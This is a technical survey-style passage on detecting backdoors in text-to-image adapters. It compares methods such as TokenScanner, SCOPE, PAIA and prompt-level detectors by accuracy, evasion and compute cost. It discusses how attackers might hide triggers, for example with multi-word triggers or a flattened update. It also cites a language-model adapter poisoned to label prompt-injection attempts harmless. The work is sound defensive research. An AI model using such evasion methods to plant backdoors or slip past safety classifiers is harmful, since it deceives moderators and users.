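The high-scoring tokens often include words that resemble the trigger. If an adapter's trigger is "fashion", for example, "fashionable" may also score highly. The rank-one formula predicts this, since any token whose vector is close to the trigger's aligns similarly with $\bar h$. Liu and Zhang report that most of these neighbouring tokens could also activate the backdoor. They conclude that a backdoor affects a region of tokens, not just the exact trigger.

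TokenScanner allows for a few neighbours by comparing the top five tokens with the top twenty, but a larger group can make this ratio fail. This happened in one case when Liu and Zhang tried the method on two newer base models, Hunyuan-DiT and SANA, with two task-injection triggers and two look-alike letters from Rickrolling. The secret key "pass=9071" raised the scores of more than 900 neighbouring tokens. In all other cases, TokenScanner caught every backdoor at a 10% false positive rate and ranked the trigger in the top five.

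Suppose 900 tokens score 9 each and all the others score 1. The top five and the top twenty then have the same average score, so the ratio is 0.25, as low as it can be, even though the adapter responds strongly to the trigger. Comparing the top 1,000 with the top 4,000 gives

$$\frac{900\times9+100\times1}{900\times9+3{,}100\times1}=\frac{8{,}200}{11{,}200}\approx0.73$$

This change restored the detection rate to 100% in the real test, but the researchers knew which adapter was backdoored. A defender who doesn't know how far a trigger's effect has spread would have to try several group sizes, and each additional test raises the chance of flagging a clean adapter. Even after a correct detection, the defender might have to check hundreds of words.

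### Does a backdoor affect a region of words?

Other research supports the idea of a region, but not always the same region. Chen and Zhu (2026), in *When Backdoors Go Beyond Triggers*, studied how a poisoned text encoder treats prompts that don't contain the trigger. They used Rickrolling to link a trigger character to one of three targets: a black-and-white style, a blurry style or a dog. Their framework, SEMAD, compares the vectors that the clean and backdoored encoders, $f_{\text{clean}}$ and $f_{\text{bd}}$, produce for the same prompt $x$:

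$$\mathrm{drift}(x)=1-\cos\big(f_{\text{clean}}(x),\,f_{\text{bd}}(x)\big)$$

The test of the black-and-white backdoor used 120 prompts that combined 20 subjects with six phrases such as "grayscale photo", and another 120 that used neutral phrases such as "close-up photo". Average drift was 9.43 times as high for the black-and-white prompts as for the neutral ones. The ratio was 3.17 for the blurry style and 1.50 for the dog.

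The drift also affected the pictures. In one example, the backdoored model responded to "a black and white photo of a cat" with a colour picture, although the prompt didn't contain the trigger. For some prompts in this group, the CLIP similarity between prompt and picture fell by 0.10, or about a third. The average change differed significantly from that for neutral prompts ($p<0.001$), but not for the dog backdoor ($p=0.83$). Chen and Zhu point to somewhat larger losses among the worst-affected dog prompts, but the gap is small and disappears in the worst 1%.

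They suggest that the damage results from two conflicting goals in training. One pulls triggered prompts towards the target's vector, while the other tries to keep clean prompts where they were. The target itself then moves little, but the area around it becomes distorted. To test this, they took a prompt $x_0$ near the target and $M$ slight variations $x_i$, and measured how much the encoder's change, $\Delta f(x)=f_{\text{bd}}(x)-f_{\text{clean}}(x)$, differed between them:

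$$\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^{M}\frac{\lVert\Delta f(x_i)-\Delta f(x_0)\rVert_2}{\lVert f_{\text{clean}}(x_i)-f_{\text{clean}}(x_0)\rVert_2}$$

The ratio is high when a small change of wording greatly alters the backdoor's effect. It was higher around black-and-white prompts than around neutral ones, and the differences lay mostly along a few directions.

This region surrounds the target, whereas the neighbouring tokens that Liu and Zhang describe surround the trigger. The findings are compatible. Prompts containing the trigger drifted the most in Chen and Zhu's tests, which fits TokenScanner's ranking of the trigger first in every Rickrolling adapter. But words such as "monochrome" may also rank highly when the target is a black-and-white style. Such words would be misleading in a search for the trigger but would help identify the target.

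The drift also depends on how the attacker plants the backdoor. When Chen and Zhu used Textual Inversion, which does not change the encoder's weights, prompts about black-and-white photos still matched their pictures about as well as before.

More direct evidence about the words around a trigger comes from language models. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) describes adapters trained to recognize prompts that try to hijack a chatbot. The backdoor made them label such prompts harmless after the phrase "per RFC 8472 section 3.2", which cites a numbered internet standard. With 50 poisoned examples, citations of other RFCs with section numbers triggered the backdoor 96% of the time, while citations of other authorities, such as "per ISO 27001 section 4.2.1", triggered it only 17% of the time. The backdoor had generalized to other phrases containing "RFC", but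 not to technical citations in general.

The spread grew with the number of poisoned examples. With 20 examples, the original trigger worked 53% of the time and new RFC citations 26%. With 25, the figures were 100% and 92%. But an adapter for another language model responded to almost any phrase beginning with "per" instead. A different trigger, "system override authorized by admin token A7X", hardly spread beyond close variants. A defender therefore can't predict from a trigger which other words will activate the backdoor.

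A backdoor in an image adapter can also affect words other than the exact trigger. When Lyu and colleagues trained MasqLoRA too aggressively to turn "cool car" into a cat, the word "car" began to produce cats too. Chew and colleagues found that words close in meaning to the trigger activated an EvilEdit backdoor but not one planted in the text encoder. Backdoors often have such side effects, but which other words are affected, and how much, depends on the attack.

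### Triggers the scan could miss

The exposure argument implies that a trigger should be harder to find if it was rare in training. In many of the attacks that Liu and Zhang tested, the trigger appeared frequently in the training data. MasqLoRA puts the trigger in 30% of its training data, and concept hijacking makes a poisoned copy of every clean picture, so half of its examples contain the trigger.

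An attacker can't keep lowering the share of poisoned examples, because the backdoor eventually stops working. In Lelle's first model, 10 poisoned examples had almost no effect, and a success rate above 90% required 23, or about 4% of the data. In a larger model, 15 were enough, or less than 3%. If image adapters behave similarly, there could be a wide range of exposure rates at which the backdoor works reliably but the trigger is less prominent than in these tests. The range is narrower for small training sets, since one triggered picture in twenty is already 5%.

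Triggers made of several words are harder to find. TokenScanner can find a phrase if one of its tokens produces a strong response alone. The trigger in *Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* is a combination of a subject, an action, an object and a scene, in any wording. During the attack, a penalty keeps the keys and values for parts of the combination close to those of the clean model, so that an incomplete version doesn't activate the backdoor. This is likely to suppress the response that TokenScanner looks for in single tokens. It would also undermine a search that builds the trigger one token at a time, because the first few tokens would have little effect.

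TokenScanner's four templates also lack the rare sentence structure that triggers the IBA attack from *Trigger without Trace* (2025), and no choice of token can supply it. For paired adapters such as those in *LoRango*, the trigger isn't in the prompt at all.

There may be other ways to hide a backdoor from the scoring formula. Planting it only in the value matrices would reduce the contrast in the rank-one example from 81-fold to ninefold, if the keys responded equally to both words. Confining it to fewer than half of the layers might hardly change the median. Liu and Zhang didn't test attackers who knew how TokenScanner works, so it isn't clear whether such a backdoor would still produce its target reliably.

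TokenScanner also depends on its 200 reference adapters, which are split among the three types. Public adapters that change only the text encoder are scarce, so the researchers trained all 60 reference adapters of that type themselves. A 90th-percentile threshold based on 60 adapters is imprecise, and could plausibly flag anywhere from about 4% to 19% of new clean adapters from the same source. Public adapters may also differ from the ones the researchers trained, and the overall false-positive rate of 10.95% doesn't measure the rate for this type. A new base model needs a new reference set, and any backdoored adapters in that set would tend to raise the threshold, letting other backdoored adapters pass.

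### Scoring the tokens in a real prompt

Liu and Zhang also adapted the method to check incoming prompts. This version, TS-I, is the prompt-level detector that missed some MasqLoRA triggers because of activation words. It scores each token in the user's prompt instead of in a template, and takes the highest score. For a full model, it calculates the weight update by subtracting the weights of the matching clean base model, so it can't check a full model whose base is unknown. It flags a prompt whose score exceeds the 95th percentile of 1,000 clean prompts' scores. If both the denoiser and the text encoder have changed, TS-I first divides each part's score by its median on the clean prompts, then uses the larger result.

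Across 15 settings from ten attacks on adapters and full models, TS-I averaged an AUC of 99.3%, compared with 86.8% for NaviT2I. TS-I detected 95.9% of triggered prompts and wrongly flagged 3.7% of clean ones.

These figures may somewhat overstate how well the method works, because the clean prompts were again general image captions, and the altered weights may respond strongly to the object that a backdoor replaces even without the trigger.

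A scan of single tokens is likely to miss triggers that consist of a combination of meanings or a sentence structure. TS-I detected every prompt with either kind of trigger, while NaviT2I detected 28% and 38% of them, respectively. The text encoder gives each token a vector that reflects the words around it, so the weights can respond to the whole sentence through its individual tokens. The weights therefore contain a trace of such a backdoor, but a defender needs the right sentence to detect it.

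## Searching for whole prompts that reveal what an adapter learned

A scan of single tokens can miss a trigger that needs a whole sentence, and the uploader's description often doesn't help. *What Lurks Within?* (Yuan, Ma and colleagues, 2025) examined the listings of 100,200 adapters on Civitai and found that most gave no activation word. Several groups have therefore developed ways to find a complete prompt that shows what an adapter has learned.

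They were mainly looking for undisclosed subjects, such as real people or copyrighted characters. A backdoor's target is also something the adapter has learned and the uploader hasn't disclosed, so the same methods might find it.

### Recovering a prompt from example pictures

PEZ (Wen et al., 2023) starts from pictures of the suspected content. It treats the prompt as a row of vectors, one for each token, and adjusts them by gradient descent until the text matches the pictures. It repeatedly replaces each vector with the nearest one in the vocabulary so that the final prompt consists of real tokens.

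Qiu and colleagues tested PEZ by giving it only the pictures, then trying the resulting prompt on the adapter. Because PEZ doesn't examine the adapter itself, it is seriously limited as a way to find backdoors. Given pictures of the Nike logo, it should return words that describe the logo, but nothing in the pictures points to the trigger "sportswear". The defender also has to guess the target before searching.

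In *Uncovering Activation Keys in the Dark*, Sharma, Tan and colleagues (2025) search the adapter itself. According to Liu and Zhang, the method takes a lot of computation because it repeatedly renders images to look for inputs that bring out what the adapter has learned. Liu and Zhang also note that it aims to discover hidden concepts, not to detect backdoors. Three of the six authors later worked on SCOPE, which does most of its searching without rendering.

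### Measuring alignment with the adapter's update

SCOPE, the method behind the three criteria that Qiu and colleagues proposed in October 2026, looks for an adapter's "dominant hidden concept", the main thing its maker trained it to draw. A moderator using SCOPE has the adapter and its base model, but no reliable description, activation word or example pictures.

The best prompt $p^*$ is the one that maximizes a weighted sum of the three criteria:

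$$p^*=\arg\max_p\big[\alpha\,\mathrm{Coh}(p)+\beta\,\mathrm{Dist}(p)+\gamma\,\mathrm{Align}(p)\big]$$

Coherence, $\mathrm{Coh}$, is how similar the prompt's images are to one another when the adapter is loaded. Distinctiveness, $\mathrm{Dist}$, is how much they differ from the base model's images. Both require rendering, so SCOPE can't calculate them for every possible prompt. It first shortlists prompts by their alignment with the adapter's weight update, which it can calculate without rendering, and then renders only the shortlisted prompts.

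For each layer that reads the prompt, SCOPE takes the two input directions, $v_1$ and $v_2$, to which the update responds most strongly. It scales each token's vector to length 1, giving $\hat h$, and computes

$$g=(v_1^\top\hat h)^2\,(v_2^\top\hat h)^2$$

A token with components of 0.6 and 0.5 along the two directions scores $0.36\times0.25=0.09$, while one with components of 0.9 and 0.05 scores about 0.002. Multiplying the two terms favours tokens that align with both directions.

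The formula uses the strengths of the directions only to choose the top two. Suppose those strengths are 3 and 1. The update's squared response is then $9\times0.36+0.25=3.49$ for the first token and about 7.29 for the second, yet SCOPE scores the second token about 44 times lower. This could make backdoors harder to find, because a trigger may align with only one direction.

SCOPE scores the layers in three groups: the text encoder, the key and value matrices in the first half of the denoiser, and those in the second half. It leaves out the query matrices because their input depends on the image being generated.

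### Building words and prompts

CLIP's tokenizer splits unfamiliar names into pieces, so SCOPE has to assemble candidate words before it can assemble prompts. It takes the 30 highest-scoring opening pieces from each group and attaches each to every possible final piece, because two pieces can align well together even if the second scores poorly alone. It then inserts a middle piece into the most promising results. A composed word must score at least as high as its best piece.

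For each group, SCOPE keeps 30 words and 20 common two-word phrases. A full prompt uses three of these units from each group, or nine units if the adapter changes all three groups. Nine units allow about 7.5 trillion combinations, even ignoring order.

The units can't simply be ranked one by one, because the text encoder's vector for each unit depends on the rest of the prompt. SCOPE therefore encodes the whole prompt $p$ again each time and averages the scores of its $N$ units:

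$$\mathrm{SAS}(p)=\frac1N\sum_{a\in p}R(a\mid p)$$

Here $R(a\mid p)$ takes the best-scoring token within unit $a$ in each layer, then averages over the layers in that unit's group.

An evolutionary search looks for prompts with a high average. Each of its three runs starts with 48 prompts and lasts 100 generations. The search combines units from the better prompts and replaces some units at random. To stop near-copies from taking over, only the best prompt in each group of similar ones competes on its score. Every few generations, the search also tries every available replacement for each unit in some of the best prompts.

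The shortlist contains the five best prompts from each run, some more varied prompts that also scored highly, and shortened versions. The prompts don't read like sentences. For an adapter that draws the video game character Chun-Li, the final prompt repeated "chunli" inside longer strings such as "chunligirl". For an invented person named Elise Rowan, the search recovered both names as separate words.

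### Choosing a prompt from paired pictures

SCOPE renders each shortlisted prompt five times with the adapter and five times without it, using the same five starting noise arrays. It discards a prompt if its pictures are less alike with the adapter than without it. The measure is the average similarity between pairs of pictures, as in UFID. SCOPE ranks the remaining prompts by

$$\text{score}(p_i)=\mathrm{Con}(p_i)+0.5\;\mathrm{Dist}(p_i)$$

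The new term, consensus, is the average similarity between a prompt's pictures and the pictures that the other remaining prompts produce with the adapter. Distinctiveness is 1 minus the average similarity between the prompt's pictures and the base model's pictures for all the remaining prompts.

Suppose the invented "mirael" adapter, which draws a woman with silver hair, also has a backdoor that produces a cat. Two prompts on the shortlist produce the woman, and a third happens to contain the trigger and produces the cat. The two prompts for the woman have a similarity of 0.9 to each other and 0.5 to the cat, so each has a consensus of 0.7. The cat's consensus is 0.5. If distinctiveness is 0.4 for the woman and 0.6 for the cat, the final scores are 0.9 for the woman and 0.8 for the cat. SCOPE therefore returns a prompt for the woman, even though the cat differs more from what the base model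 draws.

That is the right answer for SCOPE's purpose, because the adapter is meant to generate the woman. But it means SCOPE can render a backdoor's target and then reject it as an outlier.

### How closely the pictures matched

Qiu and colleagues tested SCOPE on 164 adapters for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL. They downloaded 48 from sharing sites and trained the other 116 themselves, using 19 real and 10 invented people. For each person and base model, they trained one adapter with the person's name and one with an opaque string of letters and digits.

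They measured success as the distance between the pictures that the recovered prompt produced and reference pictures of the concept. With $Y$ as the CLIP vector of a produced picture and $\bar\mu$ as the average direction of the reference vectors, the discrepancy is

$$\Delta=1-\mathbb{E}\big[Y^\top\bar\mu\big]$$

Even the true activation word wouldn't score zero, because pictures of the same concept vary. If two such pictures typically have a similarity of 0.8, new pictures made with the activation word would score about $1-\sqrt{0.8}\approx0.11$.

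The main test used Stable Diffusion 1.5 adapters with readable names and compared SCOPE with five methods adapted from related tasks. *DriftScope* (Laria, Han and colleagues, 2026) identifies the tokens whose meaning changes most when someone adapts a model. CompCon, from *Discovering Divergent Representations Between Text-to-Image Models* (2025), searches for visual details that one model adds and another does not, and for the prompts that produce them. VisDiff describes the differences between two sets of pictures, and DPO-Diff-EPO searches for prompts that make the two models' pictures diverge. PEZ was the only one that received example pictures.

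| Method | Real people | Invented people | Anime characters | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO-Diff-EPO | 0.552 | 0.449 | 0.490 | 0.509 |
| CompCon | 0.543 | 0.462 | 0.404 | 0.475 |
| DriftScope | 0.451 | 0.437 | 0.416 | 0.435 |
| VisDiff | 0.396 | 0.333 | 0.393 | 0.383 |
| PEZ | 0.171 | 0.196 | 0.190 | 0.183 |
| SCOPE | 0.078 | 0.178 | 0.123 | 0.114 |

SCOPE's mean of 0.114 suggests that its prompts work about as well as an activation word. PEZ had example pictures but not the adapter, so SCOPE's advantage over it doesn't show that the pictures are useless. A method with both might do better than either. The other four look for any difference between the two models, and an adapter can change many things besides its main subject.

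SCOPE also chose its prompts with the same CLIP model that later scored them, which may have raised its scores. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that the results need checking with other encoders and human judges.

A second test checked whether the recovered prompt could distinguish the right concept from a wrong one. The researchers tested each adapter for its true concept and one unrelated concept, and counted a discrepancy of 0.3 or less as a "yes". SCOPE was correct in 98% of cases, compared with 95% for PAIA, a method that checks for a given concept, and 94% for PEZ. These percentages fit a set of 51 adapters, or 102 cases, with two mistakes for SCOPE, five for PAIA and six for PEZ, so the gap between the methods is small. Using only one unrelated concept per adapter also makes this an easy test of specificity.

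SCOPE did somewhat worse on SDXL, with discrepancies of 0.111 for real people, 0.212 for invented ones and 0.173 for anime characters. Art styles, which have no single face or object common to all the pictures, were harder on both base models, with discrepancies of 0.264 on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 0.249 on SDXL.

### Which parts of SCOPE matter

Qiu and colleagues repeated the main test after changing or removing one part at a time:

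| Change | Mean discrepancy |
|---|---|
| None | 0.114 |
| No alignment search | 0.393 |
| Two random directions instead of the two strongest | 0.334 |
| The two weakest directions | 0.398 |
| The best individual units, without searching combinations | 0.173 |
| Random combinations of the selected units | 0.135 |
| No composed words | 0.122 |
| No rendering stage | 0.130 |
| Rendering stage without the coherence check | 0.123 |
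| Rendering stage without consensus | 0.208 |
| Rendering stage without distinctiveness | 0.119 |

Most of the result comes from the alignment search, which works only with the strongest directions. Combining the best individual units did worse than combining the selected units at random, which confirms that units need to be scored in context.

The result most relevant to backdoors is that rendering the pictures and ranking them without consensus (0.208) was worse than not rendering them at all (0.130). Some prompts on the shortlist must therefore produce consistent pictures that are far from both the base model's output and the adapter's main subject. Qiu and colleagues treat these pictures as noise, which they are on a clean adapter, but on a backdoored adapter some of them might show the target.

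### Opaque names and makers who hide the concept

A readable name makes the search easier. Stable Diffusion can already draw some celebrities by name, and SCOPE can assemble a name from pieces. The pairs of adapters trained with names and opaque strings show how much this helps:

| | Readable name | Opaque string |
|---|---|---|
| Real people, Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.078 | 0.224 |
| Invented people, Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.178 | 0.292 |
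| Real people, SDXL | 0.111 | 0.204 |
| Invented people, SDXL | 0.212 | 0.358 |

The average discrepancy roughly doubled, from 0.129 to 0.252, which is still below the cutoff of 0.3. The average for invented people on SDXL is above the cutoff, so SCOPE must have failed on at least some of those adapters. SCOPE composes words only from letters, so it can't assemble a string with digits and has to reach the person through other words. A secret key such as "pwd=123" would cause the same difficulty. SCOPE also excludes look-alike foreign letters, so it can't return Rickrolling's Cyrillic o.

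Qiu and colleagues also tested a maker who knows that SCOPE relies on the strongest directions and tries to spread the update more evenly. During training, the maker adds a penalty on the concentration of the singular values $\sigma_j$:

$$\mathrm{SC}=\frac{\sum_j\sigma_j^4}{\big(\sum_j\sigma_j^2\big)^2}$$

An update with one direction has a concentration of 1, and an update with $r$ equally strong directions has a concentration of $1/r$. The attack reduced the average concentration from 0.127 to 0.013. These adapters had rank 128, so the lowest possible value was about 0.008.

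The attack rarely hid the concept from SCOPE. About 86% of the adapters could still draw the person when given the name, and SCOPE failed on 4% of those. These percentages are consistent with 25 of 29 adapters and one failure among those 25, so few that the true failure rate could plausibly be as high as 20%. The maker in this test also still used readable names. Nobody combined an opaque string with a flattened update, which would be an obvious next step for someone trying to hide a concept.

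SCOPE can provide evidence of undisclosed content, but Qiu and colleagues warn that a failed search does not show that an adapter is harmless. They tested only single adapters for base models with the older type of denoiser, not merged adapters or newer designs.

### Checking for a concept chosen in advance

Yuan and colleagues' PAIA tests whether an adapter has learned a particular concept, such as a named celebrity. It requires a few pictures of that concept and doesn't search for a prompt. A site could use it to check uploaded adapters against a list of people or characters it doesn't allow.

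PAIA adds noise to each example picture and has the model predict the noise, with and without the adapter. If the adapter has learned the concept, it should help the model more on these pictures than on unrelated ones. With base weights $\theta$ and adapted weights $\theta'$, the difference in error at step $t$ is

$$d_t=\mathbb{E}\Big[\lVert\epsilon_{\theta'}(z_t,t,C(y))-\epsilon\rVert_2^2-\lVert\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,C(y))-\epsilon\rVert_2^2\Big]$$

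Suppose the adapter reduces the base model's error on a picture of the celebrity from 0.100 to 0.080, a difference of $-0.020$. If it raises the error on an unrelated picture from 0.100 to 0.105, the difference is $+0.005$. PAIA measures these differences for a set of unrelated pictures, trains an outlier detector on them and reports that the adapter has learned the concept if the detector classifies the celebrity's values as outliers.

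The defender doesn't know the right prompt $y$, so PAIA uses an automatic caption of the picture. Yuan and colleagues argue that the substitution matters little in the later denoising steps, when the picture is mostly settled. They prove an upper limit on how much the prompt can affect a cross-attention layer, but part of that limit stays constant throughout denoising, so the proof doesn't show that the prompt's influence fades. Their measurements are more convincing, and show that attention in the later steps concentrates on the token that marks the start of the prompt. CLIP gives this token the same vector in every prompt, because each token's vector reflects only that token and the ones before it.

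The early steps reveal more about the concept but depend more on the prompt. In the early, noisier half of the steps, PAIA applies the adapter to every layer except the cross-attention layers, which stay as they are in the base model. In the later half, it applies the whole adapter.

In controlled tests on celebrities and cartoon characters, PAIA was 92% accurate. PEZ followed by an image classifier reached 75% and 77%. Yuan and colleagues then tested PAIA on 690 popular Civitai adapters, asking about the right concept and an unrelated one for each:

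| Category | Adapters | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrities | 174 | 94.0% | 94.7% | 93.1% |
| Cartoons | 145 | 96.9% | 97.2% | 96.6% |
| Video games | 192 | 95.8% | 94.4% | 97.4% |
| Films | 179 | 92.7% | 91.8% | 93.9% |

These percentages correspond to recognizing the right concept in 657 of the 690 adapters and wrongly reporting the unrelated one in 39. Many of the errors involved closely related concepts, such as two *Star Wars* characters.

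Yuan and colleagues also trained 60 adapters to produce a celebrity or cartoon character in response to an unrelated word, as a simple imitation of a backdoor. PAIA was 94% accurate on the celebrities and 92% on the cartoons. But each adapter had learned only that celebrity or character, so the test covered hidden activation words but not hidden behaviours in adapters that also have an advertised one. In a separate test, adapters that had learned two or three concepts were about as easy to check as those with one, but none of those concepts was meant to be hidden.

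PAIA would probably do worse on a carefully planted backdoor, because an automatic caption of the target picture is unlikely to contain the trigger. PoisonLoRA's task injection is especially difficult because it edits only the key and value matrices, which PAIA leaves out in the earlier half of the steps. In the later half, PAIA includes the edit but doesn't supply the secret key. Yuan and colleagues say that finding deliberately concealed concepts would probably require new methods.

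### A backdoor beside an honest style

None of these papers tests its method on an adapter with both a working style or character and a separate backdoor. Chen and colleagues came closest when they searched for prompts that produce consistent and distinctive pictures. Their search found a PoisonLoRA adapter's advertised style but not its trigger.

SCOPE's additional criterion, alignment with the update, could help because a backdoor may make up much of the update even if it is a small part of what users see. In Liu and Zhang's tests, TokenScanner usually ranked the trigger first in adapters with hijacked concepts. If SCOPE's score behaved the same way, the trigger would have a good chance of reaching the shortlist.

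But SCOPE's score would be low for a trigger that aligns strongly with one direction and barely with the second, however large its response. Adding the squared components, weighted by their strengths, would fix this and bring the score closer to TokenScanner's.

Even if the trigger reaches the shortlist, it will probably share a prompt with up to eight other units, some related to the activation word. For a hijacked concept, the pictures might show the silver-haired woman in a shirt with a Nike logo. SCOPE would count this as a good picture of the woman, and a moderator might not notice the logo. Chew and colleagues found that long prompts can also weaken a trigger. SCOPE shortens some prompts, but it removes the units that contribute least to alignment, regardless of what they change in the picture.

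One change would be to search again after removing the first concept from the update. Let $a$ be the activation word's vector, scaled to length 1. The remaining update is

$$\Delta W'=\Delta W\,(I-aa^\top)$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. This update no longer responds to $a$, so a second search would have to find something else. A trigger whose vector has a cosine similarity of 0.3 to the activation word's keeps about 95% of its length after the removal ($\sqrt{1-0.3^2}$). With a similarity of 0.95, it keeps only 31%, so the removal could hide a trigger that resembles the activation word. An art style may also take up several directions, and a second search could simply find more of the same style. Qiu and colleagues suggest repeating the search when an adapter has several strong concepts, but they did not test this.

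The rendering stage would also need to change, because consensus rejects the pictures that a search for backdoors should examine. SCOPE could instead group the pictures and show a moderator one example from each group. The moderator would then have to look at more irrelevant pictures, judging by how much worse the results became without consensus.

A better comparison would ask what each word changes, both with and without the adapter. For a suspected word and a particular result, let $q$ be the rate at which the result appears. The change due to the adapter is

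$$(q_{\text{adapter, word}}-q_{\text{adapter}})-(q_{\text{base, word}}-q_{\text{base}})$$

In Chen and colleagues' tests, "sportswear" produced a Nike logo at least 91% of the time with a hijacked adapter and 13.8% with the base model. If neither draws the logo without the word, the hijacked adapter increases the word's effect by at least 77 percentage points. A clean adapter, with which the logo appeared in 4% to 11% of pictures, would slightly reduce the effect. An advertised style that appears with or without the word would cancel out. The defender would still need to know which feature to count, or use a general measure of how much the picture changed.

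These changes would still not show whether an adapter is backdoored. SCOPE returns a prompt for any adapter, and a second search would return another even if the adapter were clean. To interpret the result, a site would need to know how strong the second concept usually is in clean adapters, and none of the experiments measures this.

Searching whole prompts should improve most on scanning tokens when the trigger is a combination of words, because SCOPE's prompts can hold several words at once and it scores each word in the context of the others. But an evolutionary search changes a few units of a prompt at a time and keeps the changes that raise its score. An attack that suppresses the response to incomplete combinations could therefore defeat this search, as it could defeat one that builds the trigger one token at a time.

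## Computing cost and false alarms

SCOPE renders only a shortlist of prompts because rendering usually takes more computation than any other step. Zhai and colleagues timed three prompt-level detectors on an RTX 3090 graphics card, with 50 denoising steps per image and one prompt at a time. UFID took 33.0 seconds per prompt, T2IShield 7.4 and NaviT2I 1.2.

The number of denoising steps explains most of the difference. Let $T_{\text{text}}$, $T_{\text{step}}$ and $T_{\text{dec}}$ be the times for one pass through the text encoder, one denoising step and decoding one image, and let $K$ be the number of words that NaviT2I masks. Then, approximately,

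$$\text{UFID}=4T_{\text{text}}+200T_{\text{step}}+4T_{\text{dec}},\qquad \text{NaviT2I}=(K+1)(T_{\text{text}}+T_{\text{step}})$$

T2IShield's 50 steps took 7.4 seconds, or about 0.15 seconds each. At that rate, UFID's 200 steps take 30 seconds, which leaves about 3 seconds for decoding and comparing the pictures. The test captions contained about six words to mask, so NaviT2I needed seven steps. Even a prompt that filled CLIP's 77-token limit with such words would take about as much computation as generating one and a half images.

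In the table, a dash means that there is no runtime to compare.

| Method | Unit | Images rendered | Other work | Time and hardware | Comparable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UFID | prompt | 4, plus the user's own | image comparison | 33.0 s, RTX 3090 | yes |
| T2IShield | prompt | none beyond the user's own | 50 denoising steps | 7.4 s, RTX 3090 | yes |
| NaviT2I | prompt | none | about 7 denoising steps | 1.2 s, RTX 3090 | yes |
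| BlackMirror | prompt | 5, plus the first picture | object lists, about 3 vision-language queries | 25.5 s, two RTX 3090s | only with UFID's 24.0 s on the same machine |
| TS-I | prompt | none | scores each token | 0.00093 s, RTX 4090 | no, faster card |
| Elijah | whole model | 16 | 10 or 100 pattern updates | –, RTX A6000 | no, mostly small models |
| SCOPE | adapter | up to about 480 | at least 14,400 prompts scored | –, A40 | no |
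| TokenScanner | adapter | none | scores 49,408 tokens in 4 templates | 0.4–3.4 s after setup, hardware not stated | no |

### Checking prompts

UFID renders images from the original prompt and four variations of it. The service would have rendered the original anyway, so the 33 seconds that Zhai and colleagues measured for four images is a fair estimate of the extra work. Guan and colleagues call the slowdown acceptable, but they used A100 cards with 80 GB of memory, which can render several images in parallel. That shortens the user's wait without reducing the total computation.

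Li and colleagues timed BlackMirror at 25.5 seconds per prompt, about the same as UFID at 24.0. They report 3.1 vision-language queries, which is the average number of suspicious details to verify. The stability score requires checking each detail in five new pictures, so the second stage needs about 16 answers, in addition to the repeated object lists in the first stage. Keeping only objects that appear in at least half of those lists saves about 4 seconds per prompt, because fewer details reach the second stage.

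BlackMirror's object check could often stop early without changing the verdict. It flags an object only if the object's score averages above 0.999 over five pictures, which is impossible if it scores below 0.995 in any one of them. The detector could render one picture at a time and stop once every suspicious object had scored below 0.995 in at least one. In the BadT2I test on dogs and cats, this might have cleared as many as three-quarters of the clean prompts after one new picture instead of five. The patch and style checks have looser thresholds and would need their own stopping rules.

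T2IShield's 7.4 seconds include the 50 steps that produce the user's picture. It reads attention maps from those steps, so it adds little work for the service when a prompt passes. NaviT2I adds about a second to every accepted prompt but can reject a bad prompt before rendering begins.

For a service with 100,000 prompts a day, generating UFID's extra images would take about 38 RTX 3090s running continuously. NaviT2I would need two. TS-I, the prompt-level version of TokenScanner, would check a day's prompts in about a minute and a half on one RTX 4090.

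Setting a threshold also takes time if users can load many adapters. Liu and Zhang used 1,000 clean prompts to calibrate each detector for each model. At 1.2 seconds per prompt, NaviT2I would need about 21 minutes per adapter, or 144 days of computing for 10,000 adapters. TS-I would need about a second per adapter. UFID's own rule uses 20 clean images, which take nearly three minutes to render on an RTX 3090.

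### Checking whole models and adapters

Elijah's search for a noise trigger runs 100 noise arrays through the denoiser at each update, so 10 updates need 1,000 evaluations and 100 updates need 10,000, plus gradient computation. Generating its 16 test pictures with the original 1,000-step sampler for these small generators takes another 16,000 evaluations, so testing a candidate trigger can take more computation than finding it. A 50-step sampler would reduce the 16,000 evaluations to 800. PureDiffusion's updates must take far more computation than Elijah's because they backpropagate through up to 50 steps.

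SCOPE's evolutionary runs score 14,400 prompts ($3\times48\times100$). Every third generation, SCOPE also tries replacements for individual units in up to four prompts, which could add about 350,000 evaluations. Composing the candidate words beforehand probably requires a million or more short passes through the text encoder.

The rendering stage has a clearer upper limit. Each run can contribute five top prompts, five more varied ones and six shortened ones, so three runs give at most 48 prompts, or 480 images at ten per prompt. At the 8.3 seconds per image implied by UFID's time on an RTX 3090, rendering them would take about 66 minutes per adapter. Qiu and colleagues used A40 cards and list runtime measurement as future work.

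TokenScanner takes 0.4 seconds for an adapter that changes only the denoiser and 3.4 seconds if it must also check the text encoder. These times exclude loading the model and preparing a cache. The base model's token vectors are the same for every adapter, so a site can compute them once and reuse them. An altered text encoder produces new vectors, which presumably explains the longer time. After setup, scanning 10,000 adapters would take between 67 minutes and 9.4 hours.

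### Rendering every token

The obvious alternative, rendering four images for every token in the vocabulary and checking them for anything strange, would take about 19 days per adapter on an RTX 3090. The vocabulary has 49,408 tokens, which means 197,632 images at 8.3 seconds each. A card that rendered an image in two seconds would still need 4.6 days.

Even this search would be incomplete. Trying each token both with and without the adapter's activation word would take 38 days. Testing every two-token sequence with four images would take about 2,600 years. A person or another model would also have to decide which images were suspicious.

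### When backdoored adapters are rare

TokenScanner is fast enough to check every upload, but if backdoors are rare, most of the adapters it flags could be clean. In Liu and Zhang's main test, half of the adapters had backdoors. TokenScanner flagged 811 backdoored adapters and 92 clean ones, so 90% of its flags were right. Backdoored adapters are probably much rarer on a real site, although nobody knows how common they are.

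Suppose that 10 of 10,000 adapters have backdoors. With a true positive rate $T$, a false positive rate $F$ and a share $\pi$ of backdoored adapters, the share of flags that are right is

$$\frac{\pi T}{\pi T+(1-\pi)F}$$

At the default threshold, $T$ is 96.55% and $F$ is 10.95%, so TokenScanner would catch $10\times0.9655\approx9.7$ backdoored adapters and wrongly flag $9{,}990\times0.1095\approx1{,}094$ clean ones. The table shows the same calculation for the other thresholds that Liu and Zhang tested.

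| Threshold | Backdoored adapters caught | Clean adapters flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85th percentile | 9.7 | 1,451 | 0.7% |
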